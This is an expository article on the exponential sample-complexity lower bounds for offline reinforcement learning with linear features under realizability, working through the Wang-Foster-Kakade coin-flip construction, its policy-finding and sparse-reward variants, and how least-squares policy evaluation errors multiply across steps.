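# Exponential sample complexity under realizability alone: the Wang and Weisz lower bounds in reinforcement learning

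## What does realizability promise, and why would one expect it to be enough?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, makes a sequence of decisions in an environment whose workings it does not know at the outset, and tries to earn a high total reward. When the environment has only a few situations, or states, the learner can try every action in every state and keep a table of the results. Most problems of interest have far too many states for a table. A patient record with 100 yes-or-no entries, for example, has $2^{100}$ possible states, or about $10^{30}$. Practitioners therefore give the learner a class of functions, such as the linear functions of some chosen features, and let it search the class for one that predicts long-run reward. *Realizability* is the assumption that the class contains the true function.

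In ordinary statistical prediction, if the right answer lies in a class of moderate size and the data cover the inputs well, a modest sample is enough to find it, however many distinct inputs exist. This suggests that realizability should be nearly enough for sequential decisions too, but it can fall far short. In October 2020, Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that a learner with a fixed set of recorded data may need a number of records exponential in the number of decision steps. The same month, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved an exponential lower bound for a planner that can query a simulator in any state. Both results are surprising mainly because the one-step version of the problem is so easy.

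### A two-step decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In the small example below, every episode starts in state A and lasts two steps.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
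|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | left | 0 | B with probability 0.8, C with probability 0.2 |
| 1 | A | right | 0.3 | C |
| 2 | B | left | 1 | end |
| 2 | B | right | 0 | end |
| 2 | C | left | 0.2 | end |
| 2 | C | right | 0.5 | end |

The horizon $H$ is the number of steps, here 2. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state. Its Q-function $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ onwards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. For the policy that always goes right, $Q^\pi_2(B,\text{right}) = 0$ and $Q^\pi_2(C,\text{right}) = 0.5$. One step earlier, going left gives $0 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ and going right gives $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$. The policy goes right in A, so its value, the expected total reward from the start, is 0.8.

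The arithmetic for step 1 used only the rewards of step 1 and the Q-values of step 2. That recursion is the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + Q^\pi_{h+1}(s', \pi(s'))\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, and everything after step $H$ counts as zero. The optimal policy has a Q-function of its own, $Q^*$, which satisfies the same equation with the best next action, $\max_{a'} Q^*_{h+1}(s',a')$, in place of the policy's choice. In the example the best actions at step 2 are left in B and right in C. So $Q^*_1(A,\text{left}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, while $Q^*_1(A,\text{right})$ stays at 0.8, and optimal play opens with left. A learner that has $Q^*$ needs no further planning, because taking the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state is optimal.

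Some papers replace the fixed horizon $H$ with an infinite process in which a reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma < 1$. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ then takes the place of $H$. For example, it is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that cutting an episode off at a length of this order introduces only a small error.

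### What the learner sees and what it has to deliver

How hard it is to learn depends on how the learner gets its information, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) distinguishes several forms of access. With *offline data*, the learner receives a fixed set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. In the simplest formal version, the state-action pairs recorded at step $h$ are independent draws from some distribution $\mu_h$. With *online episodes*, the learner chooses a policy, plays it from the starting state and observes what happens, as often as its budget allows. With a *simulator*, also called a generative model, the learner names any state and action and receives a random reward and next state, without first having to reach that state. A simulator can reproduce an online episode with $H$ queries, so a problem that is hard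 with a simulator is at least as hard with online episodes. Offline data are often the only option in medicine or education, where trying out poor decisions does harm.

There are also two possible goals. *Policy evaluation* means estimating the value of a given policy to within some error $\varepsilon$. For the always-right policy, a good estimate is a number near 0.8. *Policy finding* means producing a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Since the optimum is 0.9, the always-right policy is an acceptable output when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but not when $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

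Without a function class, both tasks can require many samples. Li recalls a standard lower bound for finding a good policy with a simulator: in the worst case the number of samples is at least of order $\min\{A^H, |\Pi|, SA\}/\varepsilon^2$, where $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ the horizon, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $S$ the number of states. Evaluating a policy can be similarly hard. For example, importance sampling ignores states and reweights each recorded episode by how much likelier the target policy was to choose those actions than the policy that produced the data. If the data come from choosing uniformly at random between two actions and the target policy is deterministic, an episode that matches the target policy's actions has weight $2^H$, which is about a billion at $H = 30$. Jiang and Xie point out that this happens even in an MDP with a single state, where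 a small table is enough to evaluate any policy. Importance sampling does not use the fact that different episodes pass through the same state. Q-functions do, provided that the learner can represent them without a table.

### Linear features and realizability

The best-studied function class is the linear one. The learner has a known map $\phi$ that turns each state-action pair into a vector of $d$ numbers, its features, and the class consists of all functions $\phi(s,a)^\top \theta$ for parameter vectors $\theta$. Realizability of $Q^*$ then means that for each step there is a $\theta^*_h$ with

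$$Q^*_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta^*_h \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

The equality is exact and holds everywhere, including in states that do not appear in the data. With 50 features and 20 steps, the learner must determine 1,000 unknown numbers, whether the MDP has six state-action pairs or $10^{30}$.

In the two-step example, two features are enough to represent $Q^*$. Left and right have the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in both A and B, and the two actions in C have the vectors $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0)$. At step 2 the parameter $(1,0)$ reproduces all four rewards, and at step 1 the parameter $(0.9, 0.8)$ reproduces $Q^*$. The always-right policy has the step-1 parameter $(0.1, 0.8)$, and every other policy also has its own parameter. The features therefore satisfy a stronger property called *all-policy realizability*, which means that the Q-function of every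 policy is linear in the same features.

You can see the gap between the two properties with a single feature. Let $\phi(s,a) = Q^*(s,a)$. Then $Q^*$ is linear with parameter 1. But the always-right policy has Q-values 0.1 and 0.8 at step 1, and no multiple of the feature values 0.9 and 0.8 matches them. A separate indicator feature for every state-action pair makes every function linear, but $d$ is then as large as the table of Q-values. The hope is to find features between these extremes, with $d$ small and the functions of interest still linear.

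A method is *sample-efficient* if the number of samples it needs is at most a polynomial in $d$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and a constant that measures how well the data cover the problem, and does not depend on the number of states. A 2024 tutorial at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) sets the same target for learners that collect their own data, but also requires that the number of samples not depend on the number of actions and that computing time meet the same limits. The difference between polynomial and exponential growth is large even at short horizons, since going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies $H^3$ by 8 and $2^H$ by 1,024.

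### Coverage and completeness

Offline learning also needs an assumption about the data, for an obvious reason. If every record from state A shows the action right, then no number of records reveals what left does. Two ways of ruling this out recur in the literature. Feature coverage, the natural one for linear classes, is a condition on the data's feature covariance matrix:

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_h}\big[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0 > 0.$$

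The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much the data vary along the direction in feature space they cover least. If all feature vectors have length at most 1, the $d$ eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so the smallest is at most $1/d$. It equals $1/d$ only when all the eigenvalues do, which makes the matrix $I/d$. The data are then spread as evenly as possible over the feature directions.

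Concentrability compares visiting frequencies directly. In the version that Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use, it is a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and every distribution } \nu \text{ that some policy produces at some step.}$$

Suppose the step-2 records in the example divide evenly among the four state-action pairs. A policy can reach C with certainty and pick right there with certainty, so the largest ratio at that step is $1/0.25 = 4$. Now suppose that all the step-2 records come from B, half for each action. Concentrability fails, because some policies go to C and the data contain no records from C. Feature coverage is still perfect, since the covariance matrix is $I/2$ and $d = 2$. The learner can estimate $\theta_2$ from B alone and, by linearity, predict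 the reward for going right in C as half of the first entry of $\theta_2$, even though it has never seen C.

The comparison does not always favour the feature condition. Jiang and Xie observe that with one indicator feature per state-action pair, the smallest eigenvalue equals the frequency of the rarest pair in the data, so $1/\lambda_0$ is at least the number of pairs, whereas $C$ can stay small if no policy visits the rare pairs often. But in some MDPs, no data distribution gives a small $C$. In a binary tree where each sequence of actions leads to a different state, 30 steps give about a billion final states, and no data distribution covers them all with $C$ below a billion.

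The last definition concerns the function class again. *Bellman completeness* means that one application of the Bellman update never leads out of the class:

$$\mathcal{T}f \in \mathcal{F} \ \text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{F}, \qquad \text{where } (\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \max_{a'} f(s',a')\,\big].$$

The single-feature example satisfies realizability and violates completeness. Take $f = 0$ at step 2, which is in the class with parameter 0. The update gives 0 for left and 0.3 for right at step 1, and no multiple of the pair (0.9, 0.8) equals (0, 0.3). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that realizability puts the final answer in the class, and completeness does the same for the intermediate targets on the way to it. Chen and Jiang note that enlarging a class can destroy completeness but never realizability, so the usual remedy of choosing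 a richer model may make matters worse. Completeness is useful because it keeps errors under control from step to step. With concentrability and completeness together, Chen and Jiang bound the records needed for policy finding by a constant times $C \ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta) / (\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4)$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions in a finite class and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The number of states does not appear in the bound.

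### One step: ordinary regression

None of this extra machinery is needed when $H = 1$. Each record holds a state, an action and a reward $r = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta + \text{noise}$, and the episode then ends. Least squares, the standard method, picks the $\hat\theta$ that minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded rewards.

The source of the error is easiest to see when the feature vectors in the data are the $d$ coordinate directions, each equally frequent, so that the covariance matrix is $I/d$. Least squares then estimates each coordinate of $\theta$ by averaging the rewards from about $n/d$ of the $n$ records. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, each average has variance about $\sigma^2 d/n$. The prediction for any feature vector of length at most 1 is a weighted sum of these independent averages, with squared weights that sum to at most 1, so its expected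 squared error is also at most about $\sigma^2 d/n$. This bound holds whether or not the state-action pair appears in the data.

The same rate holds for general features. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*, showed that the squared prediction error of least squares, averaged over the data distribution, is of order $\sigma^2 d/n$ with high probability once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $d \log d$. With $d = 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 records, $\sigma^2 d/n$ is 0.001, so a predicted reward is typically off by about 0.03. If the features have covariance $I/d$, their high-probability bound gives an average squared error of at most 0.0041 with a probability of at least 98%. The squared length of $\hat\theta - \theta$ is then $d$ times as large, at most 0.041, so every prediction for a feature vector of length 1 is off by at most about 0.2.

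Wang and colleagues omit that factor of $d$ when they give the rate $d/n$ for the squared length of $\hat\theta - \theta$. That rate is correct for the squared error of a single prediction, but the squared length of the whole vector sums the squared errors of $d$ coordinates and is of order $d^2/n$. Their argument still holds because both rates are polynomial.

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that when the linear model is correct, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error over all parameters $\theta$ than least squares, and that this error is at least $\sigma^2 d/(n-d+1)$ whatever the distribution of the features. For 10 features and 10,000 records, the lower bound is again 0.001.

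Choosing actions is little harder than predicting rewards. If every prediction is within 0.05 of the truth, the action with the highest prediction is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because the learner can overrate its choice by at most 0.05 and underrate the best action by at most 0.05. By the bound of Hsu and colleagues, 145,000 records are enough for that accuracy with 10 features, again with a probability of 98%. The same number is enough whether there are six state-action pairs or $10^{30}$, even if the states in which the learner will later act look nothing like the ones in its data. In one-step problems, realizability and feature coverage are therefore enough both to evaluate policies and to find good ones.

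One might expect a longer problem to reduce to a sequence of these regressions. At the last step, the learner faces exactly the one-step problem. At the step before, it can add the recorded reward to its own estimate of what follows and predict the sum. Realizability guarantees that the true Q-function at that step is also linear, so the class contains the function the learner is trying to estimate. Repeating this back to step 1 takes $H$ regressions. If their errors only added up, an error of $\varepsilon/H$ in each would keep the total within $\varepsilon$, and the number of records needed would grow polynomially with the horizon.

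The weak point in this plan is that, at every step before the last, the quantity to predict includes an estimate the learner made itself, whereas in the one-step problem it was a recorded reward. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that with offline data realizability alone would not be enough, even under concentrability, but they could not prove it. Does the one-step guarantee carry over to $H$ steps in the especially favourable case where every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in the features and the data are spread as evenly over the features as possible?

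## How can exactly linear values and well-spread data still require exponentially many samples?

The one-step guarantee does not extend to problems with many steps. The October 2020 lower bound of Wang and colleagues holds even in this most favourable case. Their example has two actions, deterministic transitions and $H(d/2+1)$ states, so the difficulty does not come from a large state space or random transitions. With $d=8$ features and $H=20$ steps, it has 100 states, and a learner needs trillions of records to tell whether a policy is worth 0 or 1.

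### The theorem

An episode has $H$ steps, a fixed start state and rewards between −1 and 1. The learner has offline data for every step and knows the feature map and the policy it has to evaluate. Two assumptions hold, each in a very strong form:

- All-policy realizability, with a parameter vector $\theta^\pi_h$ for every policy $\pi$ and step $h$.
- The best possible feature coverage, $1/d$, at every step.

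Wang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an MDP satisfying both assumptions in which, whatever policy $\pi$ the algorithm has to evaluate, it needs

$$\Omega\big((d/2)^H\big)$$

samples to estimate the value of $\pi$ to within a constant error with probability at least 0.9. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". The bound grows with $H$ once $d$ is at least 4.

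The theorem applies to all algorithms, regardless of computing time. The hard MDP also has no easy policies. Which MDP is hard may depend on the algorithm, but the proof uses only two candidates, which differ in a single number. An algorithm with too few records fails on at least one of them.

### One special state per step

The construction exploits a simple fact about linear functions. Take $m$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_m$ of length 1 at right angles to each other, and suppose that a linear function has the value $v$ at each of them. At their average it also has the value $v$. But the average has length only $1/\sqrt{m}$, and features may have length up to 1. A state can therefore have the feature vector

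$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}(e_1 + \dots + e_m),$$

which is $\sqrt m$ times the average, and at that state the function must equal $\sqrt m\,v$. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Lecture 10*, a set of course notes that draws the construction for $d=8$, points out that this growth cannot happen when the new feature vector lies in the convex hull of the others, that is, when it is a weighted average of them. Feature coverage guarantees only that it lies in their span.

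Let $d$ be even and set $m = d/2$. Every step $h$ has $m$ ordinary states $s_h^1, \dots, s_h^m$ and one special state $g_h$. The two actions are "jump" and "stay". From $s_h^i$, jumping leads to $g_{h+1}$ and staying leads to $s_{h+1}^i$. From $g_h$, both actions lead to $g_{h+1}$, so an episode that enters a special state visits only special states from then on. Every episode starts in $g_1$.

The rewards depend on a small number $b \ge 0$. At every step before the last, the MDP looks like this:

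| State | Action | Feature vector | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_h^c$ | jump | $e_c$ | $g_{h+1}$ | 0 |
| $s_h^c$ | stay | $e_{m+c}$ | $s_{h+1}^c$ | 0 |
| $g_h$ | either | $(e_1+\dots+e_m)/\sqrt m$ | $g_{h+1}$ | $b(\sqrt m - 1)\,m^{(H-h)/2}$ |

The features are the same at the last step. The special state gives a reward of $b\sqrt m$, and each ordinary state gives a random reward of $+1$ with probability $(1+b)/2$ and $-1$ with probability $(1-b)/2$, which averages $b$. The MDP has no other randomness.

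World 0 is the version with $b = 0$, where the coin is fair and every other reward is zero. World 1 is the version with $b = m^{-H/2}$. The two worlds have the same states, transitions, features and data distributions.

### Why the values are linear for every policy

The odd-looking reward in the special states becomes clear from the value of those states. Working backwards from the last step, the value of $g_h$ under any policy is

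$$V(g_h) = b\,m^{(H-h+1)/2}.$$

The reward in $g_h$ is $V(g_h) - V(g_{h+1})$, so the rewards along the chain telescope. Brantley and Kakade define the rewards this way from the start in *RL with Linear Features*, a lecture from a 2026 Harvard course (Kakade is also one of the theorem's authors). The value grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$ with each step back from the end.

Linearity imposes only one real constraint at each step. The feature of $g_h$ is $1/\sqrt m$ times the sum of the features for jumping from the ordinary states, so its Q-value must be $1/\sqrt m$ times the sum of their Q-values. Jumping from any ordinary state earns nothing now and $V(g_{h+1}) = b\,m^{(H-h)/2}$ later. There are $m$ such terms, so the constraint requires

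$$V(g_h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot m \cdot b\,m^{(H-h)/2} = b\,m^{(H-h+1)/2},$$

which is the value that $g_h$ has. At the last step, the same check gives $b\sqrt m$ for the special state, as required.

The Q-value of staying does depend on the policy. A policy that jumps at the next step collects the rewards of the special chain from there, whereas a policy that stays to the end gets only the coin flip. This causes no trouble, because each pair of an ordinary state and the action "stay" has a coordinate to itself, and the parameter in that coordinate can take whatever value the policy produces. The full parameter vector before the last step is

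$$\theta^\pi_h = \sum_{c=1}^{m} b\,m^{(H-h)/2}\, e_c + \sum_{c=1}^{m} Q^\pi_h(s_h^c,\text{stay})\, e_{m+c}.$$

This is why half of the $d$ dimensions go to the action "stay". Without that action, every policy would be the same, all $d$ coordinates could feed the special state, and the same argument would give a bound of order $d^H$. The difficulty therefore lies in predicting long-run reward, not in choosing between actions.

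Suppose $d = 8$ and $H = 20$. Then $m = 4$, each step multiplies values by $\sqrt 4 = 2$, and in world 1 the bias is $b = 4^{-10} = 2^{-20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$.

| Step | Reward in the special state | Value of the special state | Value of jumping from an ordinary state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00195 | 0.00098 |
| 19 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000019 |
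| 20 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000019 | 0.00000095 |

The right-hand column gives the average coin-flip reward for the last step, since there is no next state to jump to. The value at the start is 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 0.

The example does not depend on these exact features. Wang and colleagues remark that nearly orthogonal vectors would also work, and that the weights in the special state's feature may be unequal as long as their sum is large enough.

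### What the records contain

At every step, the data distribution is uniform over the $m$ ordinary states and the two actions. These $d$ state-action pairs have feature vectors $e_1, \dots, e_d$, so the covariance matrix is $I/d$, the best possible.

No record starts in a special state, so the learner never sees a reward from one. It does see special states as next states, because half the records before the last step show a jump to $g_{h+1}$. It can look up their features and work out how to reach them. The data can omit the rewards from special states and still satisfy feature coverage because the special feature lies in the span of $e_1, \dots, e_m$, all of which the data cover.

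An episode that starts in $g_1$ passes only through special states under any policy, while the data come only from ordinary states, so concentrability fails completely on this instance. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) stress that feature coverage is strictly weaker than concentrability, so the theorem did not settle the conjecture of Chen and Jiang.

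Now compare the records in the two worlds. Before the last step, every record shows a reward of 0 and a transition that is the same in both worlds, so these records are useless for telling the worlds apart, however many there are. The last-step records are flips of a single coin, the same one in every ordinary state and for both actions. The coin is fair in world 0 and has a bias of $b$ in world 1. Suppose that the learner even knows the whole construction and lacks only the value of $b$. The policy is worth 0 in one world and 1 in the other, so an estimate with an error below 1/2 identifies the world. (The limit of 1/2 is exact, since a learner that always answers 1/2 is off by exactly 1/2 in both worlds.)

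How many flips does that take? The sum of $n$ flips has an average of $nb$ in world 1 and 0 in world 0, and in both worlds it fluctuates by about $\sqrt n$. The difference stands out from the noise only when $nb$ is at least comparable to $\sqrt n$, that is, when $n$ is of order

$$\frac{1}{b^2} = m^H = (d/2)^H.$$

Any method that distinguishes a fair coin from one whose chance of heads is $1/2 + \varepsilon$, with an error probability of $\delta$, needs on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ flips. The published version of the paper (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2021) relies on this lemma, which Wang and colleagues trace to Chernoff (1972). The best method is maximum likelihood, which here means checking whether the average flip is above or below about $b/2$.

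With $d = 8$ and $H = 20$, the chance of $+1$ is 0.5 in world 0 and about 0.50000048 in world 1. The bound $1/b^2$ is $2^{40}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$. By the normal approximation, a learner needs about $6.6/b^2$ flips to be right 90% of the time, which is roughly 7 trillion last-step records. With a single step and the same 8 features, $b$ would be 0.5 and about two dozen records would be enough. Each extra step multiplies the requirement by 4. Going from 8 features to 16 at 20 steps multiplies it by $2^{20}$, about a million. The linear model has only $dH = 160$ unknown parameters.

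The instance is hard only because the data are fixed. Brantley and Kakade note that it has just $H(d+2)$ state-action pairs, so a learner that could act in the environment or query a simulator would visit them all and record the results in a table. With 8 features and 20 steps, a single episode is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the first reward is 0.5 in world 1 and 0 in world 0.

More recent work has not weakened the theorem. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, presents the $(d/2)^H$ bound as the field's basic hardness result. Newer positive results also assume all-policy linear realizability, but they require more of the data. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) covers policy evaluation, and Zheng (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization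 with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, gives an efficient algorithm for finding a good policy. Both require complete recorded episodes and data that cover whatever any policy visits. The coin-flip instance provides neither, so these results do not contradict the bound.

### From evaluating a policy to finding one

The coin-flip instance does not by itself make it hard to find a good policy. Every episode runs along the special chain, where rewards do not depend on the action, so all policies have the same value and a learner needs no data to output an optimal one.

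Wang and colleagues fix this by adding a new first state with two actions. The action "exit" gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. The action "enter" gives no reward and leads to $g_1$, where the hard instance starts as before.

| First action | Total reward in world 0 | Total reward in world 1 |
|---|---|---|
| exit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| enter | 0 | 1 |

In world 0 the best first action is to exit, and in world 1 it is to enter. The wrong action loses 0.5 in either world. To choose correctly, the learner has to know which world it is in, and it can learn that only from the coin.

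The extra state can be added without violating the assumptions. For example, we can put $m$ copies of it at the new first step, start the episode in one of them, and give each of the $d$ pairs of a copy and an action its own coordinate. The Q-values at that step are then linear for every policy. Uniform data over the $d$ pairs have covariance $I/d$. These data look the same in both worlds, because each sample has either a reward of 0 and a move to $g_1$, or a reward of 0.5 and an exit that ends the episode in a state with a zero feature vector and no further reward.

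Wang and colleagues state the conclusion for policies with a suboptimality (the gap to the best policy's value) of at most 0.5. But a policy that always exits has suboptimality 0 in world 0 and exactly 0.5 in world 1, so it meets that standard without any data. For a learner that must output a deterministic policy and succeed with probability 0.9, the problem is hard at every accuracy strictly below 0.5.

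Randomised policies lower the threshold further. A policy that enters with probability $p$ loses $p/2$ in world 0 and $(1-p)/2$ in world 1, so at $p = 1/2$ it loses 1/4 in both worlds, again with no data. Foster and colleagues define suboptimality as an average over the learner's own randomness. Under that definition, a learner that flips a coin once and commits to exiting or entering also loses 1/4. Changing the exit reward cannot raise the threshold above 1/4. If the reward is $x$, a policy that enters with probability $1-x$ loses $x(1-x)$ in both worlds, which is largest at $x = 0.5$.

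The problem is again fully hard when the learner must come within $\varepsilon < 1/4$ of the best policy. In world 0, its policy may enter with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, which is less than 1/2. In world 1, it must enter with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is more than 1/2. The policy's entry probability therefore shows which world the learner is in, and telling the worlds apart takes on the order of $(d/2)^H$ flips.

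For the averaged criterion, a standard information bound (Pinsker's inequality) limits how far $n$ flips can shift the learner's average entry probability from one world to the other. The limit is about $b\sqrt n/2$, and the required shift is at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$, so

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{4(1-4\varepsilon)^2}{b^2}.$$

With $d = 8$, 20 steps after the entry decision and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 1.6 trillion last-step records. It correctly falls to zero as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1/4.

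An exit with a known reward is a general tool. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses one to turn a lower bound for evaluation into one for policy improvement in a different kind of MDP, setting the exit's value between the two possible values of the hard part. *17. Introduction*, a chapter of RL Theory's online lecture notes, describes how to manipulate the data given to a policy-finding method and use the method to decide whether a given policy's value is above or below a threshold. A binary search over thresholds then finds the value. With the exit gadget, the answer is reliable when the threshold is more than $2\varepsilon$ from the true value, where $\varepsilon$ is the method's accuracy. A good policy-finding method therefore yields a good evaluation method with only a few repetitions, so a lower bound for evaluation also applies to policy finding.

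### Sparse rewards and data from a real policy

The data in the coin-flip instance may seem artificial, because no policy starting from $g_1$ ever visits an ordinary state, so nobody could have collected them by running episodes. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish such general data from admissible data, whose state-action pairs follow the frequencies with which some policy visits them. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues build another instance whose data come from one fixed policy. Its rewards are deterministic and sparse, and only two states give a nonzero reward, both at the last step.

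This sparse-reward instance has $d$ actions instead of two. Set $k = d/2 - 1$. From the second step on, every step has $k$ ordinary states, one special state and two marker states, "plus" and "minus". An episode that reaches plus stays in plus and earns $+1$ at the end, and one that reaches minus earns $-1$. In a special state, $k$ "branch" actions lead to the $k$ ordinary states of the next step, and the remaining actions, called gambles, lead to plus or minus. Ordinary states lead to the next special state, except at step $H-1$, where they lead to plus with probability $(1+b)/2$ and to minus otherwise.

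The target policy goes from the start to the special state $g_2$ and gambles there. A gamble in $g_h$ reaches plus with probability $(1 + b\,k^{(H-h)/2})/2$, so its value is $b\,k^{(H-h)/2}$. Its feature vector is $(e_1 + \dots + e_k)/\sqrt k$, where $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the feature vectors of the ordinary states. Under the target policy, each ordinary state has the same value as a gamble in the special state at the next step, so the value of a gamble is multiplied by $\sqrt k$ with each step back. The policy's value is 0 if $b = 0$ and 1 if $b = k^{-(H-2)/2}$.

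The data-collecting policy chooses uniformly among all actions at the start and among only the branch actions in special states, so it never gambles there. Only the transitions from ordinary states at step $H-1$ differ between the two worlds. They go to plus slightly more often than to minus if $b > 0$. The proof therefore gives a bound of order $(d/2-1)^{H-2}$, although the theorem in the appendix states the weaker $(d/2-1)^{H/2}$. For $d = 8$ and $H = 20$, these are $3^{18}$, about 390 million, and $3^{10}$, about 59,000.

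The paper's description of the data has a small gap at the last step. Ordinary states at step $H-1$ lead only to plus and minus, so the data policy never reaches the last special state, and the data don't cover the feature directions of that state's branch actions. The result still holds, because the last-step rewards are the same in both worlds and the learner can know them in advance. Reassigning the unused directions to different actions in plus and minus also restores coverage up to a constant factor.

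Using data from a real policy weakens the theorem. A learner can always evaluate that policy by averaging the recorded rewards at each step and adding up the averages, so no lower bound can cover every policy, as the one for the coin-flip instance does. For the instance with data from a real policy, Wang and colleagues also weaken the realizability assumption, requiring only that the Q-function of the one target policy be linear. All-policy realizability fails in this instance when $b > 0$. Under a policy that branches in the special states, the ordinary states are worth less while the gamble keeps its value, so the gamble is no longer worth $\sqrt k$ times the average of the ordinary values.

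The decisive quantity is the average of a noisy reward in the coin-flip instance and a transition probability in the sparse-reward instance. Wang and colleagues infer that a small error in estimating either one can grow geometrically as it propagates back to the first step.

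## How do the errors multiply, and does it happen in practice?

The coin-flip instance is hard for every algorithm, so it does not by itself show how a particular algorithm goes wrong. The obvious algorithm to examine is the one suggested by the one-step problem, which runs one regression per step, starting from the last step. Wang, Foster and Kakade derive an exact formula for its error, which explains why it fails on their instance and when it works.

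### Least-squares policy evaluation

The plan is known as least-squares policy evaluation (LSPE). Its inputs are the policy $\pi$, the feature map and $N$ records for each step. It sets the estimated value after step $H$ to zero and then, for $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$, does the following:

1. For each record $(s, a, r, s')$ of step $h$, compute the target $y = r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')$.
2. Find the $\hat\theta_h$ for which $\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta_h$ fits the targets best in the least-squares sense.
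3. Set $\hat V_h(s) = \phi(s,\pi(s))^\top\hat\theta_h$ for every state $s$.

The final estimate is $\hat V_1(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the start state. The regression can include a ridge penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, which keeps $\hat\theta_h$ from becoming very large when there is little data in some direction. Step 3 gives a value to every state, including those that never appear in the data.

### An exact formula for the error

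Let $e_h = \hat\theta_h - \theta_h$ be the parameter error at step $h$, and take $\lambda = 0$ for now. The target in a record differs from the true Q-value for two reasons. The reward and the next state are random, which adds noise with mean zero. The target also uses an estimated value for the next state, which is off by $\phi(s',\pi(s'))^\top e_{h+1}$. Least squares is linear in its targets, so the two contributions add:

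$$e_h = n_h + M_h\, e_{h+1}, \qquad M_h = \Big(\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i \phi_i\,\bar\phi_i^\top.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of record $i$ and $\bar\phi_i$ that of its next state with the action $\pi$ would take there. The vector $n_h$ is what the regression returns when its targets are the noise alone. Substituting from the last step back to the first gives

$$\hat V_1(s_1) - V_1(s_1) = \phi(s_1,\pi(s_1))^\top\big(n_1 + M_1 n_2 + M_1M_2 n_3 + \dots + M_1\cdots M_{H-1}\,n_H\big).$$

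Lemma 5.1 of Wang, Foster and Kakade squares this identity and adds a term for the ridge penalty. The lemma is an equality, so it introduces no slack. Each noise term $n_h$ is as small as in the one-step problem, but it is multiplied by $h-1$ matrices before it enters the final estimate. The size of the final error depends on whether those products stay bounded.

On the coin-flip instance, only the last step has noise. At step $H$, LSPE averages the flips in each of the $m = d/2$ ordinary states and predicts the special state's value as $1/\sqrt m$ times the sum of the averages. One step earlier, every record of a jump leads to that special state, so all $m$ regressions on jumps return the same number, $\hat V_H(g_H)$, and the estimate for $g_{H-1}$ is $\sqrt m$ times that number. Each earlier step multiplies the estimate by $\sqrt m$ again. Brantley and Kakade describe this as extrapolating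 $\sqrt m$ further than the data reach, $H$ times in a row.

If each state-action pair appears equally often, the whole computation collapses to

$$\hat V_1(g_1) = m^{H/2} \times (\text{average of the } N/2 \text{ last-step rewards recorded for jumps}).$$

With $d = 8$ and $H = 20$, the multiplier is $2^{20}$, about a million. The table tracks the error when each step has one million records.

| Step | True value of the special state in world 1 | Typical error of its estimate |
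|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0000019 | 0.0028 |
| 19 | 0.0000038 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 0.00195 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,483 |

Both columns double with each step back, so the error is 1,483 times the value at every step. An error of 0.0028 is small compared with rewards of size 1, but far larger than the value that matters at the last step. The backward pass only makes this existing mismatch easier to see.

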